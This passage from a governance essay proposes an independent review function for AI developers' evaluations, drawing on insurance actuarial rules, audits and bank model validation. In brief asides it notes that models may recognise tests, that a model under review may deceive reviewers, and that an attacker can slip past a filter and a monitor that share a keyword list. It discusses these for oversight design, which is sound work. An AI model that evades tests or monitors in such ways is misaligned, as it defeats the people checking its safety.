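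These replies answer most of the objection where it concerns ability, because retests and forecasts can show within a year or two whether a team's estimates tend to be low. They answer less of it for behaviour, since near misses are few and models may recognise the tests, and almost none of it for the probability of a catastrophe. A reviewer could honestly sign an opinion that the model can solve 45 of the 90 tasks, but should refuse to sign one on whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% or 0.1%.

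## The mandate, independence and qualifications an AI review function would need

The reviewer of the invented hacking test found ten impossible tasks and two unreported runs, and found that the model scored 50% rather than 30% with better tools. This review required the complete logs, a second team to run the model, and a way to reach the board without going through the head of testing. A developer with a launch date has reasons to withhold all three, so a law creating a technical review function would have to guarantee them.

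### A draft mandate

The table lists eight duties and powers that such a law could give the function. Most adapt Articles 268 and 272 of the Delegated Regulation, and the rest draw on Irish rules.

| Duty or power | Origin in insurance |
|---|---|
| 1. Review every evaluation behind a release decision, including the tasks, the elicitation and the full log of runs | Article 272(1) to (3); the false claims data at RSA |
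| 2. Compare earlier estimates with retests, incidents and near misses | Article 272(4) |
| 3. Give an opinion on the release policy and on each major release | Article 272(6), on underwriting |
| 4. Give an opinion on the safeguards | Article 272(7), on reinsurance |
| 5. Report to the board before each major release and once a year | Article 272(8), which requires only the yearly report |
| 6. See all relevant data and question any member of staff | Article 268(2) |
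| 7. Report major problems promptly to the board, and to the regulator if the board doesn't resolve them | Article 268(3); Ireland's 2014 reserving rules |
| 8. Open its work to an outside reviewer at regular intervals | Ireland's reviewing actuary |

The draft leaves out the first duty in Article 48 of the directive, coordinating the calculation. That duty makes the actuarial function partly responsible for the figure it checks, and AI developers already have testing teams that can coordinate their own work.

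An insurer sells thousands of policies, so the actuarial function gives an opinion only on the general rules for selling them. An AI developer makes few major releases a year, so its reviewers could comment on each release as well as on the general rules, such as which safeguards each score requires.

The factors that can make a premium inadequate under Article 272(6) have fairly close counterparts in AI. Just as inflation raises the cost of claims on old policies, better tools let an attacker do more with an old model. Anti-selection could also occur. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 want help with serious crimes. Its competitors get better at refusing such requests, and 2,000 of their criminal users switch to this developer. The number of dangerous users triples while the total hardly changes, and a reviewer who looked only at the model would not notice.

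Each opinion should name the model version, safeguards and uses it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of leading developers, with conclusions that lapse automatically once a key assumption stops being true. An opinion on a chatbot should likewise lapse if the company gives the same model control of its customers' computers.

Unrestricted access creates a security risk at an AI developer that insurers don't face. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it elsewhere without the safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses tiers of access and closed rooms for the most sensitive material. Reviewers mostly need to run the model and read its logs, which they can do without being able to copy the weights.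 If the company refuses them something they need, they should report the refusal in their opinion and count it against the company, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for outside auditors.

Article 268 doesn't protect an actuary from dismissal or budget cuts. At an AI developer, only the board should be able to appoint or dismiss the head of the review function and set their pay. The board should also have to give the regulator its reasons for a dismissal, as EU insurers must from January 2027.

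### Safeguards as a kind of reinsurance

Reinsurance and AI safeguards both limit losses, and both may fail when most needed. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and a separate monitor catches 90% of those that get past it. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of the requests succeed. But if both rely on the same list of suspicious words, an attacker who avoids those words can get past both, and up to 5% could succeed. Actuaries similarly worry about reinsurers that might all fail after one storm.

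Safeguards are only partly comparable to reinsurance. A reinsurer pays money after a loss, up to an amount stated in a contract, and a rating agency may have judged whether it can pay. A safeguard has to work before the harm happens. If it fails, nobody owes the company anything, and most of the people harmed are probably outsiders. Attackers, unlike storms, also look for gaps in the protection against them. An opinion on safeguards would therefore go out of date sooner than one on reinsurance, and reviewers would need to have people attack the safeguards as well as read about them.

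### Internal audit

Other designs would give parts of this work to different people. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that boards depend too heavily on what executives choose to tell them. It proposes that a chief risk officer tell the board how large the risks are, and that the head of internal audit tell it how far to trust that account.

Schuett would let the auditors examine the evaluations in detail. They could ask why the company had not tested for a particular ability, challenge convenient interpretations of results, and try to predict later results from early ones to see how well the tests generalise. Auditors with enough technical skill could even test a model for deception themselves. They would also review security and check whether the company followed its own safety framework.

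At this point an internal audit team starts to closely resemble the technical review function. But Gomez and colleagues describe pressures that could push the team towards easier work. They distinguish audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. Audits of the model need scarce specialists, and their findings go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are the cheapest and cause the least delay, but auditors can approve good procedures that nobody carries out. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had documented procedures for handling security incidents, yet in 2017 attackers exploited a known flaw that it had not patched.

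An internal auditor is well placed to check whether the reviewers do their job. If the auditor also redid the evaluations, nobody inside the company would be left to check that work.

### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is too dependent on the company to give credible assurance. They propose four levels of outside audit and explain clearly what each would miss.

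At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, but not those that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal. An auditor at this level would probably have accepted RSA's claims database as accurate. At the second level, auditors gather direct evidence over several months and repeat the company's evaluations. They should be able to detect sloppy work and selective reporting of good results, but could still miss problems in areas they didn't sample, or a long-running effort to conceal something.

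The two higher levels would involve continuous monitoring, and the highest is meant to catch even determined deception. Neither level was feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for advanced developers generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

External reviewers can question an assumption that everyone in the company shares, and can compare one developer with another. They are less likely than internal ones to hear about a test that staff abandoned because the early results looked bad.

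### Model validation in banks

American banks have long had people check their statistical models, such as those that estimate loan losses. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

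Before a bank first uses a model, validators normally examine the reasoning behind it and compare its output with actual outcomes. The Federal Reserve also describes two practices with no close equivalent in Article 272. Banks commonly keep an inventory of all their models, including those still in development, and they consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions.

At an AI developer, an inventory would make it harder to overlook a model that the company uses only internally, and a check for shared assumptions might reveal that five reassuring evaluations all relied on the same faulty tool.

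However, the guidance is a weak precedent for a legal duty. The Federal Reserve will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and expects it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are too new and fast-changing. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the other two regulators, says the regulators plan to ask for views on banks' use of both.

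| Design | What it is best placed to see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review function | Tests that staff changed or dropped along the way | Mistakes that reviewers and testers share |
| Internal audit | Whether staff and reviewers follow the rules | A poor test that followed the correct procedure |
| Outside audit | Assumptions that nobody in the company questions | Events between visits and files nobody hands over |
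| Bank-style validation | Unreviewed models and errors common to several models | Whether the release policy built on the models is sensible |

A large developer could use all four without much duplication. Reviewers would validate the evaluations and keep the inventory, internal auditors would check that the reviewers had done so, and outsiders would repeat a sample of the work. Schuett warns that boards can tire of overlapping reports, and suggests that checkers use the same terms and combine reports where they can.

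If a legislature required only one of these, an outside audit at the second level would probably be the better choice, because a company's own reviewer can't be independent of the company. But outside auditors would do better work if the company also had an internal reviewer who had kept the logs in order and knew which tests had caused arguments.

### An opinion or a veto

The actuarial function can't stop an insurer from selling a policy, and there are good reasons not to give AI reviewers a veto over releases either. A reviewer with a veto shares responsibility for every release they allow, and may later defend those decisions instead of examining them. Executives would also try harder to get an accommodating person appointed. And when the evidence is poor, the board is the right body to decide how much risk to accept.

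The case for a veto is that a board can read a clear warning and release the model anyway. Schuett notes that a company can't take back a model once it has published the weights. By contrast, an insurer that ignores its actuary's opinion on pricing can at least raise premiums the following year.

A middle course seems best for most releases. The company would have to wait for the opinion, but the board could overrule it by giving written reasons, and the regulator would receive both. For a release of model weights, the law could go further and require either a favourable opinion or the regulator's consent.

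Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, and say that even a rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks. Eight weeks is about half that interval, so reviewers would have to work alongside the testers instead of waiting for them to finish. The law should also set a deadline for the opinion, running from the day the reviewers receive a complete file.

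Banks sometimes use a model before validation when the need is urgent. The Federal Reserve then expects them to tell users about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. An AI developer could have a similar exception. During a wave of cyberattacks, for instance, it could give a few vetted customers a model that finds flaws in their software before the model has been reviewed. Someone outside the product team would have to decide what counted as urgent.

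### Whether reviewers should run evaluations

Reviewers who never run tests will gradually lose the skill to criticise them. They may also be among the few people in the company who know how to measure a particular danger, and forbidding them to measure it would waste that knowledge. The Federal Reserve similarly says that the quality of validation at banks depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure.

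But a reviewer who designed the hacking test would find it hard to tell the board that ten of its tasks were impossible. The simplest rule is that reviewers may run any test as a check, but may not produce the result they are checking. The second team in the invented example followed this rule.

Staff who move from testing to reviewing would need to wait before reviewing their own earlier work. Gomez and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods of this kind for internal auditors who come from technical or safety teams. A year would probably be enough, since the company is likely to have replaced the model and much of the test by then.

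### One signature

The Central Bank of Ireland makes one person answerable for the opinion, which avoids the risk of a team sharing responsibility so widely that nobody feels responsible. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that financial audits had better results when the lead auditor was required to sign them. They suggest that AI auditors might sign too, partly so that a respected name can't be put on somebody else's work.

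One person can't be an expert in computer intrusion, virology and statistics, and the threat of a lawsuit might deter good candidates. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that outside auditors could refuse to examine the riskiest systems if their potential liability far exceeded their fees. They want carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

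The head of the review function could sign the whole opinion, with specialists signing the parts they wrote. The law could then punish a signatory for lying, hiding a disagreement or certifying checks that nobody had made, but not for an honest estimate that proved wrong. Ryan's four signatures at RSA are a reason not to expect too much deterrence from this arrangement.

### The regulator's copy

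If reviewers report only to the board, a board that wants a low estimate can keep unfavourable findings to itself. Irish insurers already send their actuary's opinion to the Central Bank, which has proposed that they also routinely send the report supporting it.

There are two serious arguments against adopting this. Engineers may say less to a reviewer whose notes could reach the government. A detailed account of how to get dangerous help from a model is also dangerous itself, so each extra copy adds some risk. Schuett sees an advantage in letting whistleblowers take sensitive concerns to internal auditors, who can alert the board without the information leaving the company.

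These arguments justify limiting what the regulator receives, but not withholding everything from it. It could receive every signed opinion and any reasons the board gave for overruling one, and inspect the underlying files at the company's offices. Reviewers should also be able to contact the regulator without permission if the board leaves a serious concern unresolved. At Equitable Life, a junior actuary's objections reached only the two men who disagreed with him.

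### The second reviewer

Irish insurers with the highest impact rating need a second actuary's review every two years. If major models still come out every 110 days, six or seven would appear between reviews. A yearly review therefore seems more sensible, with an extra one after any serious incident. The outside reviewer should choose which releases to examine and repeat some of the evaluations from the original logs.

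Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their first level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at their second level $1 million or more. The revenue threshold for the main duties in California's SB 53 is $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

How to pay reviewers is harder to settle, since a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to be gentle. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The proposed contribution is 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies at 2025 levels. That would pay for many reviews at the second level. The people running a voluntary fund would still have to worry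 about upsetting its contributors, so a compulsory levy would be safer.

### Small developers

Solvency II has lighter rules for small insurers. From 2027, some of them will be allowed to give several key functions to one person, a change BaFin calls a major step forward for European supervisory practice. Cost is a similar concern for young AI companies. For one that spends $10 million a year, even the cheapest outside audit would take 3% to 6% of its budget.

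But a developer's size is a poor guide to the danger its AI poses. An insurer with few customers can't owe very much, but an AI developer can train a very capable model without any customers. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has not made selling products a priority. An exemption based on revenue could let such a company avoid review entirely.

The exemption also must not depend on the company's own evaluations, or a low score would exempt the company from having that score checked. The amount of computing power used in training would be harder to manipulate, although it is a weaker indicator of what the model can do. Another possible criterion is whether the company had produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the previous year, which Brundage and colleagues use to illustrate what they mean by leading developers. Someone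 independent would have to judge whether a company met this criterion.

Small companies above the threshold could share a reviewer or hire one from outside. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British bank that fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

### No profession to expel anyone from

An actuary has passed examinations and can lose the right to practise. The Society of Actuaries in Ireland also has a standard that its members must follow when they write the actuarial function's report. People who review AI evaluations have no comparable qualification that can be withdrawn, and a board cannot easily tell whether a reviewer is an expert.

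The lack of an established profession for AI reviewers is a weakness, but Equitable Life's actuaries belonged to an old and respected profession whose guidance set no standards of performance. Solvency II also requires suitable knowledge and experience, not membership of a professional body. A law could therefore create the job before a profession exists. The regulator would approve each head of function, as in Ireland, and could ban anyone who signed a dishonest opinion.

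Brundage and colleagues want the people who evaluate AI to set up an accreditation programme, with certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies, to inspect AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Both ideas would work for in-house reviewers too, but examinations written in 2027 could test methods that are obsolete by 2029.

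Until such a programme exists, the best qualification is probably a record of past work. The head of the function should have run capability evaluations personally, be able to read the code and logs, and understand sampling error. They should also have shown that they can write a plain report with an unwelcome conclusion. This is the hardest to verify, and an approval interview would reveal little about it.

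### Whether actuaries could do it

Actuaries would like a larger role in overseeing AI. The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) calls them well placed for that role because they combine technical skill with professional standards. The paper is educational and not binding. It refers actuaries to the 2011 American bank guidance, which the Federal Reserve replaced five months after the paper came out with a version that leaves out generative AI.

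The Actuarial Association of Europe made a more specific proposal in 2026. *The Value of Consultation* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) reports that the association asked the European Commission to recognise sign-off under the actuarial function as meaningful human oversight for Articles 14 and 6(3) of the EU's AI Act. The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee such systems, and Article 6(3) exempts some systems that don't materially affect decisions.

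The proposal concerns insurers' own use of AI and would give actuaries no role at the companies that develop advanced models. Its main advantage is that insurers could use a check they already have instead of building another. The association also argues that systems should be classified by how much autonomy they have and how they affect individuals, not by how sophisticated their statistics are.

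Whether an actuary's sign-off would amount to human oversight depends on what the actuary signs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for people who can understand a system while it operates, and override or stop it. An annual opinion on the overall underwriting policy wouldn't help a customer whom the system wrongly charged double mid-year. Sign-off on a particular pricing model, with authority to withdraw it, would come much closer to oversight. The Actuarial Association of Europe has an interest in sign-off being recognised as oversight, since that would make its members harder to replace.

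Actuaries could certainly teach AI reviewers how to compare estimates with experience and how to explain uncertainty to a board, but they are less equipped to teach elicitation. For *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work*, Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson (2023) surveyed 104 people, mostly British actuaries, and interviewed 37 in the first half of 2023. Participants said that few practitioners were able to review AI and machine learning work, and some of the techniques they had in mind were far simpler than today's models. Many actuaries have surely learned much since then, but using AI to set premiums is still poor preparation for judging whether a model could break into a power station's computer systems.

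### Too few reviewers

Schuett found few candidates who understood both AI and internal audit, and suggested hiring some people from each field and training them in the other. Brundage and colleagues would also draw on universities, where many researchers have the technical skills and might welcome the income.

The twelve companies with published safety frameworks would need only 72 reviewers in total if each employed six. But most suitable people already work on evaluations, either at the developers or at the outside organisations that test their models. If a law required review functions immediately, developers could weaken those outside organisations by hiring their staff. Applying the requirement first to the three or four most advanced developers would reduce this problem.

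AI agents can take over some of the routine work, such as searching transcripts for runs that contradict a report, but a person still has to sign the review. Reviewers should be wary of relying on the model under review, or a closely related one, because it may have the fault they are looking for.

### A finding that costs nothing

When an actuary persuades an insurer to raise the best estimate of its liabilities, the insurer's capital falls at once, and if it falls too low, the supervisor must act. The actuary doesn't need a veto because the capital rules attach these consequences to the estimate.

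No such rule applies to AI developers. If a reviewer finds that a model solves 50% of the hacking tasks rather than 30%, nothing in the company's accounts has to change, and the board could file the report without acting on it.

Something else has to give the finding force. The most direct option is a law that requires the stronger safeguards when a reviewed score is above 40%. Customers and insurers could add to the pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will charge less for companies with credible assessments, but concede that the scale of the possible harm makes this difficult. Insurers can price the risk of faulty software much more easily than the risk of a global disaster.

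However, giving the findings force also puts pressure on the reviewer. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a finding that delays it by 30 days costs $300 million, and everyone at the company will know who wrote it. Insurers' capital rules create the same kind of pressure, and in the American data the weak insurers were the ones that reserved too little.

### Reviewers who own shares

Article 275 of the Delegated Regulation, reproduced in EIOPA's *Remuneration policy*, bars insurers from tying the variable pay of staff in the key functions to the performance of the units they oversee, so an actuary's bonus can't depend on the motor department's results. For staff whose work materially affects the insurer's risks, the insurer must also defer a substantial part of variable pay for at least three years, and those staff must promise not to hedge against losing it.

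Copying this rule, which separates a reviewer's pay from the performance of one department, would change very little at an AI developer. Employees there often receive much of their pay in shares, whose value depends on the whole company's performance. If a reviewer holds shares worth $3 million, and delaying an important model would cut the share price by 2%, an honest opinion that led to a delay would cost the reviewer $60,000.

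Owning shares may well encourage a reviewer to catch embarrassing errors, because shareholders also lose from a careless release. Schuett gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Shares give a reviewer much less incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because a shareholder can lose only the value of the shares, while other people bear most of the harm.

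Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors in outside audits from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and would require everyone else involved to disclose theirs. They would let other shareholders take part because many experts own such shares, and former employees of private companies often can't sell at short notice.

The head of a review function should meet the stricter standard and receive cash instead of shares. Other reviewers could keep shares they already had, but they would disclose them and not review any release likely to move the share price much. Replacing shares with cash would make the job expensive to fill, because the salary would have to make up for shares that might have multiplied in value. A developer that refused to pay the difference would probably end up with reviewers who weren't skilled enough to be hired for its testing team.
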